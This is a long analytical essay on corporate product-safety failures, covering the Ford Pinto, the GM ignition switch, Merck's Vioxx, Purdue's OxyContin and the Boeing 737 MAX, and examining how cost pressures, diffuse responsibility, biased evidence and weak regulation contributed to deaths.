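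The trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $3.5 million. In 1981 the appeal court upheld that amount, rejecting both Ford's request to remove the damages and Grimshaw's request to restore the original sum. Tamura argued that punitive damages were justified because, with compensation alone, leaving a defect can be cheaper for a company than repairing it. Yet the reduced award was less than 0.05% of Ford's $7.7 billion net worth, and a sixth of what Ford would save by waiting, as estimated in the 1971 report.

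Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and similar Mercury cars in June 1978, after NHTSA made an initial finding that they were defective. That August a van hit a Pinto in Indiana, and three teenage girls burned to death. According to Hidden Brain's *The Halo Effect*, the recall notice reached the mother of two of the girls six months later. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, and the case was one of the first in which an American state criminally tried a manufacturer over a defective product. Ford got the trial moved to the small town of Winamac, away from the local publicity, according to Richard Epstein, a law professor who wrote about the case in 1980.

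The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980, but it had a narrower question to answer than the Grimshaw jury. Indiana's reckless homicide law had only recently come to cover this kind of conduct, so prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Ford was reckless in failing to warn owners during the 41 days before the crash. The judge also excluded most of the documents about the car's design. The acquittal is therefore weak evidence about what Ford's managers did in 1970.

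### Who decided?

Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash tests, told the Grimshaw jury that the company's highest executives knew the tank was weak and went ahead to save money. Ford had pushed him into early retirement. Copp said this was because of his views on safety, while Ford cited absences and poor work. Copp's successor agreed, however, that the test results had gone up the chain of command.

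Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that Ford never made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car. They see the Pinto as the routine product of separate departments inside Ford, at a time when neither the industry nor its regulator had settled how a small car should perform when hit from behind. No federal rule covered rear-end collisions when the Pinto went on sale, and many engineers took it for granted that small cars were more dangerous than large ones.

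I find it hard to square the strongest form of this with Copp's successor, or with the 1971 report.

Senior people at Ford did have the test results. Lee and Ermann are more convincing when they explain why so few of those people thought the car was unsafe, and one Ford employee has described how that felt.

Dennis Gioia joined Ford with a business degree and a low opinion of corporations, hoping to change one from the inside. By 26 he was Ford's recall coordinator. Texas Public Radio (2020) reports that he twice raised concerns about the Pinto and both times voted against a recall after looking at the evidence.

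Gioia (1992), in *Pinto fires and personal ethics*, explains this with the psychological concept of a script, a learned routine for handling a familiar situation. He constantly had accident reports to sort, and looked for either a part that failed often or a fault he could trace to a clear cause. The first reports of burning Pintos showed neither. When he later learned of the crash tests, they seemed to show that the Pinto performed like other small cars. He drove a Pinto himself. Gioia writes that before and after his time at Ford he would have said the company had a duty to recall the car, but that while he worked there he did not see the question as an ethical one.

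Rae (2015), in *New Yorker article*, a post to a system safety mailing list, observes that Gioia's test of a "traceable cause" meant in practice a pattern that would persuade senior executives. If so, what Ford was willing to pay for had already shaped what Gioia, its recall coordinator, counted as a defect. He published his account some 17 years after leaving the company, and he has an obvious interest in appearing thoughtless rather than callous. But he doesn't excuse himself, and GM's engineers later made a very similar mistake.

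### The General Motors switch

In 2002 GM engineer Ray DeGiorgio approved an ignition switch that turned with far less force than the company's specification required. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, and the steering and brakes lost their power assistance. The airbags also stopped working, because GM had designed them to switch off when the key left "run" so that they would not inflate in a parked car.

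Drivers and GM's own test staff soon reported stalling. GM's engineers classified it as a customer convenience problem because, they reasoned, a driver can still steer a stalled car to the side of the road. They did not connect the stalling with the airbags. The classification meant that a fix needed a business case, whereas GM required safety problems to be fixed regardless. Company documents from 2005 estimated that a better switch would cost about 90 cents more per car and save 10 to 15 cents in warranty repairs. That left no business case, so GM told dealers to offer complaining customers a plastic insert for the key instead.

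Nobody in that discussion had included a figure for deaths. GM later recalled 2.6 million cars and at first linked 13 deaths to the switch. Ford's old memo had valued a life at $200,000. At that value, unadjusted for 30 years of inflation, the 13 deaths come to $1 per recalled car, about the price of the improved part.

In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, which made the defect far harder to find. Investigators could see that airbags failed in the earlier Cobalts and worked in the later ones, but GM's records showed the same switch in both. An engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in 2010, discovered the change in 2013 by comparing an old switch with a new one. DeGiorgio had said under oath that year that he knew of no change.

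As early as 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash worked out that the switch had probably disabled the airbags. GM had a copy of his report in its files for years.

### Ten years of committees

After the recall began in February 2014, GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a committee, known as VAPIR, that brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that someone would notice when a fault in one system affected another. The committee reviewed the ignition switch but did not notice that its fault could disable the airbags.

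NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes a passage saying that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees". Valukas found it almost impossible to identify anyone who had made a decision. Staff told him about the "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan with no intention of carrying it out. Insurance Journal (2014) highlighted a product safety team that tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot, and lawyers who did not act on warnings that GM could face punitive damages. Mary Barra, the chief executive, and other senior leaders apparently knew few details until late.

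Barra told the public that Valukas had found no conspiracy to hide the facts and no evidence that any employee had traded safety for cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. GM dismissed 15 people. But Valukas also described a company under severe financial strain, whose managers told staff both that cost was irrelevant when safety was at stake and that cost was everything.

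Valukas's independence is open to question because his law firm already worked for GM. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called his report a corporate defence against criminal charges. It complained that he had left out documents in which senior GM managers treated stalling as a safety defect, and had ignored death and injury reports that pointed to the switch as early as 2004. If senior managers did regard stalling as dangerous, the innocent explanation for the "convenience" label is much weaker. The record also has a gap that no investigator could fill, since some employees told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any.

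Prosecutors went further than Valukas on concealment. In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor. In return, the government deferred and later dropped charges of wire fraud and of hiding a defect from its regulator. GM admitted that some of its staff had known by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags, about 20 months before it told NHTSA. Prosecutors charged no individual. By the time of the agreement, a compensation fund run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg had accepted claims for 124 deaths. Feinberg used a more generous test than GM had, and did not reduce payments when a driver had been drunk or speeding, so his total is not strictly comparable with GM's.

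### Where cost came in

There is reasonable evidence that Ford managers knowingly delayed a cheap improvement to save money, though that evidence does not come from the memo that made the case famous. There is also good evidence of concealment at GM in the last two years, but little sign that anyone there weighed deaths against the price of a switch before then. For most of the decade, responsibility was divided among so many people that no one had to make that comparison.

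Cost still mattered a great deal. It determined which problems needed a business case, and it gave engineers a reason to accept a label that made the problem cheap to deal with. Once people had classified stalling as a convenience issue, each new complaint looked like more of the same. This is an example of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls *normalization of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

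This makes it harder to target punishment well. Tamura's argument for punitive damages assumes a company that compares the cost of fixing a defect with the cost of leaving it, and finds that leaving it is cheaper. Heavy penalties should deter such a company, but they may also lead its staff never to put the comparison in writing. At GM, a written comparison with even a rough estimate of the number of deaths would have supported using the better switch.

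## Medicines: Vioxx and OxyContin

American carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator usually acts only after something has gone wrong. Drug companies need *pre-market approval*, which means they cannot sell a medicine until a regulator has accepted evidence of its safety. Congress built up this rule after disasters such as sulfanilamide in 1937 and thalidomide around 1960. Two painkillers, Merck's Vioxx and Purdue Pharma's OxyContin, were approved and then harmed people on a large scale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied mostly on evidence from the companies, so both cases center on how the companies produced that evidence and what they told doctors about it.

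### Why a painkiller might cause heart attacks

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and swelling in inflamed joints, but blocking COX-1 can lead to ulcers and bleeding because that enzyme helps protect the stomach lining. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cites an estimate that these side effects killed 16,500 Americans a year. Merck designed rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx from May 1999, to block COX-2 but not COX-1.

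The same design gave scientists a reason to worry about the heart. Platelets, the blood cells that form clots, use COX-1 to make a substance that helps them clump together. The walls of blood vessels use COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which keeps platelets apart. Older painkillers reduce both substances, but Vioxx reduces mainly prostacyclin, so it could make clots more likely. This mechanism is still a hypothesis, according to *Cyclo-Oxygenase (COX) Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Risk*, but researchers had raised it before anyone had counted the heart attacks.

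### The VIGOR trial

In 1999 Merck began a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. Doctors in 22 countries randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take either a standard dose of naproxen or 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug. The median follow-up was nine months.

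| | Rofecoxib (4,047 patients) | Naproxen (4,029 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ulcers, bleeds and similar events | 56 | 121 |
| Serious ones among them | 16 | 37 |
| Heart attacks counted in the article | 17 | 4 |
| Heart attacks in the full data | 20 | 4 |

Vioxx protected the stomach, as Merck had hoped, although the benefit was clearer in patients who were also taking steroids. In the full data, patients taking Vioxx had 21 fewer serious stomach events and 16 more heart attacks. Deaths from heart disease and strokes occurred in 0.2% of patients in each group.

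The article reported the heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4% with Vioxx and 0.1% with naproxen, and described the difference as a reduction with naproxen instead of an increase with Vioxx. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, which was reasonable because naproxen blocks COX-1 and so interferes with clotting somewhat as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, since few people with rheumatoid arthritis would agree to go untreated for a year. Without one, nobody could tell whether naproxen had lowered the risk or Vioxx had raised it.

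But if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented about four in five heart attacks. Aspirin prevented fewer than half even in the most favourable large trial. Merck's explanation could therefore explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

### Three missing heart attacks

In 2001, the journal's editors learned from figures the FDA had made public that three more patients taking Vioxx had suffered heart attacks. They assumed the authors had found out too late to include them. In 2005, lawyers suing Merck obtained a memo dated 5 July 2000. According to *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), the memo showed that at least two of the authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication, early enough to revise the article. Curfman also told HealthDay, in *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*, that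 a Merck editor had deleted figures on heart attacks and deaths from the manuscript two days before the authors submitted it.

The three cases raised the relative risk, the rate with Vioxx divided by the rate with naproxen, from 4.25 to 5. They mattered more for patients with no history of heart trouble, among whom Bombardier and colleagues had reported no significant difference. That result had suggested that Vioxx was dangerous only for people who should have been taking aspirin anyway. Adding the missing cases raised the count in this group from 9 to 12 with Vioxx, against 4 with naproxen. The difference still fell just short of statistical significance, but it gave doctors much less reason to think that most of their patients were safe.

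Merck replied that the heart attacks happened after the trial's cut-off date and did not materially change the article's conclusions. Bombardier and the other authors from outside Merck said they had followed the rules. The editors answered in 2006 that the trial's cut-off for heart attacks was about a month earlier than its cut-off for stomach events. An earlier cut-off for the outcome that could hurt the sponsor is hard to justify scientifically.

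Merck has a better defence against the charge of hiding the cases from the government. It reported the extra heart attacks to the FDA before the article appeared, and the agency posted all 20 on its website in February 2001. The *information asymmetry* was therefore mainly between Merck and the doctors who read the journal. The original article also showed a fourfold difference in heart attack rates that a sceptical reader could see, so the missing cases probably misled doctors less than the claim about naproxen did.

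### Four more years on sale

In May 2000, Merck's senior research and marketing executives considered a trial to test Vioxx's heart risk and decided against it. The New York Times reported in 2004 that the scientists doubted such a large trial was feasible, while the marketers feared it would suggest that Merck lacked faith in its drug. Of Merck's recorded decisions about Vioxx, this one comes closest to a choice between sales and safety, though it is hard to separate the marketers' fear from the scientists' doubts as a reason for it.

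In April 2002 the FDA added VIGOR's heart findings to Vioxx's label. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 because of evidence from APPROVe, a trial it was running to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, among the trial's 2,586 patients, 46 taking Vioxx and 26 taking a placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clots. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference.

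At a Senate hearing that November, Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, defended the company's conduct, as CNN/Money's *Merck, FDA grilled at Senate hearing* (2004) recounts. He testified that Merck had acted within four days of learning the results, according to News On 6. His critics were more concerned about the four years since VIGOR. Researchers later pooled the trials available by the end of 2000 and found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack. Both Merck and the FDA could have done the same analysis at the time.

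Merck's researchers had also reported that the danger appeared only after 18 months of use, which gave the company a useful defence against claims from people who had taken Vioxx for less time. The journal corrected that report in 2006. According to NEJM (2006), the journal's statistical consultant found that the data could not show that a shorter course was safe.

### How many people did Vioxx harm?

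The best-known estimate comes from David Graham, a drug safety official at the FDA. In 2005, Graham, Campen and colleagues published a study of patients aged 18 to 84 whom Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in California, had treated with painkillers of this type between 1999 and 2001. Of these 1.39 million patients, 8,143 had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death. The researchers compared the drugs these patients had been taking with those taken by similar patients who had neither.

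People taking Vioxx had a 34% higher cardiovascular risk than people who had stopped using such painkillers some time before, according to The Pink Sheet Daily's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx*. That difference could be due to chance. Their risk was 59% higher than that of people taking celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug, and more than three times as high at large doses. The Tan Sheet's *Graham Vioxx study* reports that naproxen users had a 14% higher risk, which is the opposite of what Merck's explanation predicts.

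Graham and colleagues concluded that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Mayor's *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (2005) and many other publications repeated this estimate. Only a few months earlier, Graham had estimated 27,785 cases up to 2003, according to PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004). He reached the lower estimate by applying the risk among Kaiser's patients to the number of prescriptions Americans had filled, and the higher one by using the larger risks from Merck's two trials. The trials were randomised, which is a strength, but their patients had taken the drug steadily for months or years.

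Estimates of deaths are less certain. In *Study Blames Vioxx for Up to 140,000 Cases of Heart Disease* (2005), Graham told HealthDay that up to 40% of the cases may have been fatal, though only about 27% of those in the Kaiser study were. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* notes that VIGOR's extra heart attacks were all non-fatal.

Records from two Boston hospitals support the view that the harm from Vioxx was large enough to detect. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that stays for heart attacks at these hospitals rose by 18.5% while Vioxx and celecoxib were both on sale, and that the excess disappeared within a month of Vioxx's withdrawal. Two hospitals cannot establish a national pattern, and other things also changed in those years. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (2026) suggests there may have been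 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure comes from multiplying APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients by 80 million users, which treats someone who took Vioxx for two weeks as if they had taken it for as long as the trial's patients.

Graham blamed his own agency as well as Merck. He told the Senate that the FDA could not protect Americans from "another Vioxx". His co-author David Campen described emails inside the agency as an effort to delay their study, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*. Merck could fairly say that the regulator had known about the risk, but an agency that has approved a drug has its own reasons to resist evidence that the drug is dangerous.

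### Lawsuits and ghostwriters

By 2007, according to the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz and colleagues, nearly 30,000 people had made claims against Merck, which denied liability and promised to fight each case. Merck won most of the trials that reached a verdict. A plaintiff had to show that Vioxx, rather than age, smoking or high blood pressure, had caused a particular heart attack.

In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims, without admitting fault. In 2011 it agreed to pay another $950 million to federal and state governments, partly over allegations that its sales staff had misled doctors about heart safety. It also pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but that was for promoting Vioxx as a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. Vioxx had brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003.

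*Discovery* in these lawsuits also showed how some of the research was written and published. Joseph Ross and colleagues, who reviewed Merck's documents in 2008, found that company employees or hired writers had often drafted papers before Merck recruited an academic to be listed as first author. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* gives the example of a Merck trial called ADVANTAGE, whose published results left out some deaths. The first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, written the first draft, and then sent it to him to edit. Asked about one disputed death, he said he had relied on the heart data Merck gave him.

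Ross and colleagues had been paid consultants to people suing Merck, and they saw documents that lawyers had selected. When a company drafts a paper, the results may still be correct, but readers lose a check they think they have, because a doctor who sees a professor's name on a paper assumes that the professor has examined the data.

### What sponsorship does to results

Researchers have measured how strongly company funding is associated with favourable results across medicine as a whole, which avoids some of the problem of *selection on the outcome*. The largest summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Andreas Lundh and colleagues in 2017. It combines 75 papers. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers together compared more than 8,000 trials.

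| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 in 100 company-sponsored ones would. The figure for harms, which matters most for Vioxx, comes from only four papers and is too imprecise to support any conclusion.

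Lundh and colleagues found that company trials were about as well run as other trials on standard measures, and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which drug. As with tobacco research, the bias seems to come from other choices, such as testing against a weak competitor or picking a dose or outcome measure that favors the company's drug. The review cannot separate the effect of such choices from an innocent cause, that companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work.

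Trials that directly compare two companies' drugs help to tell these explanations apart, because two drugs cannot each be better than the other. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of them. Companies choosing to test good drugs cannot explain that pattern. VIGOR is a fair example of how the bias works. It had random assignment, proper blinding and thousands of patients, and would score well on most checklists. Its weaknesses were the early cut-off for heart attacks and the way the article described them.

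### OxyContin and the slow-release claim

To sell OxyContin, Purdue relied on a claim about addiction that it had hardly tested, whereas the dispute over Vioxx was about how Merck interpreted a trial. OxyContin is a tablet that releases oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine, over 12 hours. The FDA approved it in 1995, with a label stating that this slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The theory was that people who misuse opioids want a sudden rush, which a slow tablet would not give them. But anyone could crush or dissolve the tablet and get the whole dose at once, and the dose was large because it had to last 12 hours.

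The sentence on the label stated a belief rather than a study's finding, but it gave Purdue's sales staff what looked like an endorsement from the FDA. The FDA removed the sentence in 2001, after reports of widespread abuse. By then, the FDA official who had overseen the original review had left the agency and gone to work for Purdue.

*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes Purdue's sales campaign for OxyContin, using internal company documents obtained through public records requests. Doctors had mostly reserved strong opioids for cancer and surgery. Purdue targeted family doctors who treated ordinary long-lasting pain, a much larger market. It gave out coupons and gifts, sponsored courses on pain, and sent its representatives most often to the doctors who already prescribed the most. Its marketing material relied on a 100-word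 letter, published in a medical journal in 1980, as evidence that addiction was rare. The letter concerned hospital patients, so it was poor evidence about people who took opioids at home for months. OxyContin's revenue rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000.

### What the triplicate forms revealed

American deaths from drug overdoses rose sharply in the same years, but that alone does not show that OxyContin caused the increase. Doctors were also prescribing other opioids more freely, and some economists blame despair in declining towns. Purdue sold the drug in every state at once, which left no obvious comparison group.

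Alpert and colleagues found one in the prescription forms that five states required in 1996. Doctors in California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had to prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs on a three-part form, with one copy each for the doctor, the pharmacy and a state agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Before the launch, Purdue's market researchers found that few doctors in these states would prescribe OxyContin, and they advised the company to promote it only in other states.

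The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the rise in the overdose death rate after 1996 in states with the forms from the rise in states without them. The result estimates the effect of greater exposure to OxyContin, provided that death rates in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they roughly had before 1996. The states with the forms started with more overdose deaths than the others, and within a few years they had fewer.

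| Period | Extra overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people in states without the forms | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

If the states without the forms had required them when OxyContin arrived, they would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths over the whole period. Sales of hydrocodone, a similar opioid that the forms did not cover, were nearly identical in the two groups of states, so it is unlikely that doctors in the five states were just more cautious about all opioids. Alpert and colleagues also tested sets of five other states, and none had such low growth in deaths in all three periods.

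Alpert and colleagues conclude that Purdue's choice of where to promote the drug, rather than the forms themselves, explains most of the difference in overdose deaths. Indiana and Michigan had dropped their forms in 1994, two years before the launch. Their overdose deaths then grew almost exactly as fast as in states that had never had forms, so a lingering habit of caution does not seem to explain the difference. The five states that had forms at the launch had all dropped them by 2004, and their death rates still grew more slowly.

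That is the best causal evidence available that marketing a drug raised deaths, but the role of marketing is less certain than the rest of the finding. Alpert and colleagues have no state-by-state record of what Purdue spent at the launch. Payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016 were 44% to 71% higher per person in the states without forms, which fits their account, but these payments came long after the launch. The forms also directly discouraged prescribing while they lasted, so a state that had them might have had fewer people become dependent in the 1990s, and fewer deaths 20 years later, even if sales visits had since evened out across states.

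In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a tablet that was harder to crush. Many people who had been misusing the old tablet moved to heroin, which dealers later mixed with fentanyl. The new tablet was a real safety improvement, but it probably increased deaths for a time because so many people were already dependent when it was introduced.

Purdue's lawyers argued that the company had sold a legal, federally regulated medicine, and blamed doctors who prescribed it improperly and people who diverted the pills. There is some truth in this. Medical societies were urging doctors to treat pain more aggressively, and OxyContin relieved severe pain for many people, a benefit that Alpert and colleagues did not try to measure. Taking patients off opioids can also harm them. In 2019 the FDA warned that patients whose opioids were stopped abruptly had suffered severe withdrawal and in some cases killed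 themselves. But Purdue's defence assumes that doctors knew what they were prescribing, when the company had misled them about the drug.

### Two guilty pleas and a bankruptcy

In 2007 Purdue's affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about OxyContin's risk of addiction and abuse. The company and three executives paid about $634 million, and none of the executives went to prison. The sum was less than OxyContin had earned in 2000 alone, and by 2010 the drug's annual sales had reached $3.1 billion.

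Purdue pleaded guilty again in 2020. Finance News Network's *Purdue Pharma Re-emerges as Nonprofit Entity* lists misleading regulators and paying kickbacks to doctors among the offences in the two cases. The second settlement was nominally $8.3 billion, but Purdue had filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and the government agreed to collect only $225 million of the criminal penalties directly. The Sackler family members who owned Purdue had taken more than $10 billion out of it between 2008 and 2017, though much of that went to taxes. This resembles Shavell's problem of a company too poor to pay for the harm it does, except that Purdue's owners had moved much of the money out of reach before the largest claims arrived.

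The first bankruptcy plan, in 2021, would have protected the Sacklers from further lawsuits in return for $4.3 billion. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy court could not give them that protection without the consent of the people suing them. A new plan, worth $7.4 billion, took effect on 1 May 2026, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026). Purdue paid about $900 million that day, and the Sacklers paid about $1.5 billion and owe another $1.4 billion by May 2029. The settlement will fund treatment and prevention over 15 years. Purdue and the Sacklers must also publish more than 30 million documents.

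Purdue has closed, and its factories and products now belong to Knoa Pharma, which is owned by a non-profit foundation. Knoa still makes opioids but may not advertise them, lobby, or base anyone's pay on opioid sales (New York Attorney General, *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma*). The consulting firm McKinsey, which had advised Purdue on selling opioids, agreed to pay $125 million (Wittenberg, 2026, *Purdue's $125M McKinsey Deal Gets OK Ahead Of Ch. 11 Exit*). Most of the money from the main settlement goes to states and local governments. The plan sets aside $865 million for individual victims, some of whom have complained that it is hard to claim.

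## The Boeing 737 MAX: what official investigations found

Drug regulators judge evidence that the company supplies, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft, lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking itself. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019 two of the new planes had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Accident investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia, a committee of the US House of Representatives and federal prosecutors all examined what happened. They agree on most of the technical facts but not on how far up the company the fault went.

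### New engines on an old design

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing chose to put new engines on the 737, first approved in 1967, rather than design a successor. One industry analyst estimated that a new plane would cost about $10 billion and an update about $3 billion, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

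An update also appealed to airlines because pilots who already flew the 737 might need little retraining. Boeing aimed to design the plane so that they would not need simulator training. In December 2011, it promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had firm orders for 200 planes and options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

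The training goal affected the design. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for a backup speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. Boeing announced in July 2014 that 737 pilots would not need a simulator course, but the FAA did not provisionally agree until August 2016. The FAA later estimated that pilots could finish the computer course in about two hours.

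### One sensor at a time

The MAX's larger engines sat further forward than the old ones and tended to push the nose up when the plane was already climbing steeply. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty reading could activate it.

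In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. No rule required Boeing to share it, and the House committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

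In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They wrote in their minutes that calling it a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact".

In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The first version had worked only at high speed and needed a second kind of sensor to confirm that the plane was manoeuvring hard. The new version also worked at low speed, without that confirmation, and could move the tail surface about four times as far. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if something failed. Within hours of approving the change, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

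Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign. He told the committee that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken 10 seconds to react. He was responsible for the main design decisions, yet none of the engineers reported to him.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew cut the electrical power to the tail control. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power. The next day another crew took off from Jakarta in the same plane. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing 189 people.

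Boeing and the FAA sent pilots advice within days, without mentioning MCAS by name. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some of them asked about it. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight shortly after takeoff. The crew cut the electric power that moved the tail surface, as advised, but the plane was going too fast for them to move it by hand. They apparently restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the plane crashed with 157 people on board.

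Boeing was not the only one at fault. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including a badly calibrated sensor and gaps in the maintenance records. The US National Transportation Safety Board accepted that MCAS was a cause of the Ethiopian crash, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Even if so, the design could still have been at fault, because Boeing had relied on pilots to correct a failure in a system most of them had never heard of.

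### Delegated certification

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it uses *delegated certification*, in which a regulator lets the manufacturer's staff check compliance on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. One advantage of this arrangement is that the people who know the aircraft best examine it.

It also means the regulator often learns only what those employees pass on. One of them agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. Another asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could trigger it. In 2016 one raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation, but Boeing colleagues discounted them and nobody told the FAA. At least four of these employees knew about the 10-second test. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the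 consequences of reporting it.

The information asymmetry also existed within the FAA, where some staff knew more about MCAS than the group that needed the information. One FAA group decides how much training pilots need, while others judge whether the aircraft is fit to fly. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021 states that two Boeing pilots deceived the training group about MCAS, but that other Boeing employees told different FAA staff about its wider scope.

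The FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail itself until January 2019, after the first crash. Its draft report found that Boeing had broken no rules. The House committee called the agency's position *regulatory capture*, meaning that a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. Some evidence supports this, as FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. But the draft suggests that the rules were also weak, since even a fully independent inspector who applied them might have passed the plane.

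### The criminal case

The Justice Department charged Boeing only with conspiracy to defraud the FAA's training group. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots learned in November 2016 that MCAS operated at low speed and did not correct what they had told the group, which then left MCAS out of its training report. The department wrote that the misconduct was neither widespread nor "facilitated by senior management". Only one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, stood trial. His lawyers argued that engineers had not kept him informed, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

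Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. The fine was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing had estimated it would save by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the savings still leaves a company with an expected profit unless it is certain to be caught.

Prosecutors had not consulted the families. Judge Reed O'Connor found in 2022 that this had violated their rights, but concluded that he could not give them a remedy, according to the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud, according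 to the Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company*.

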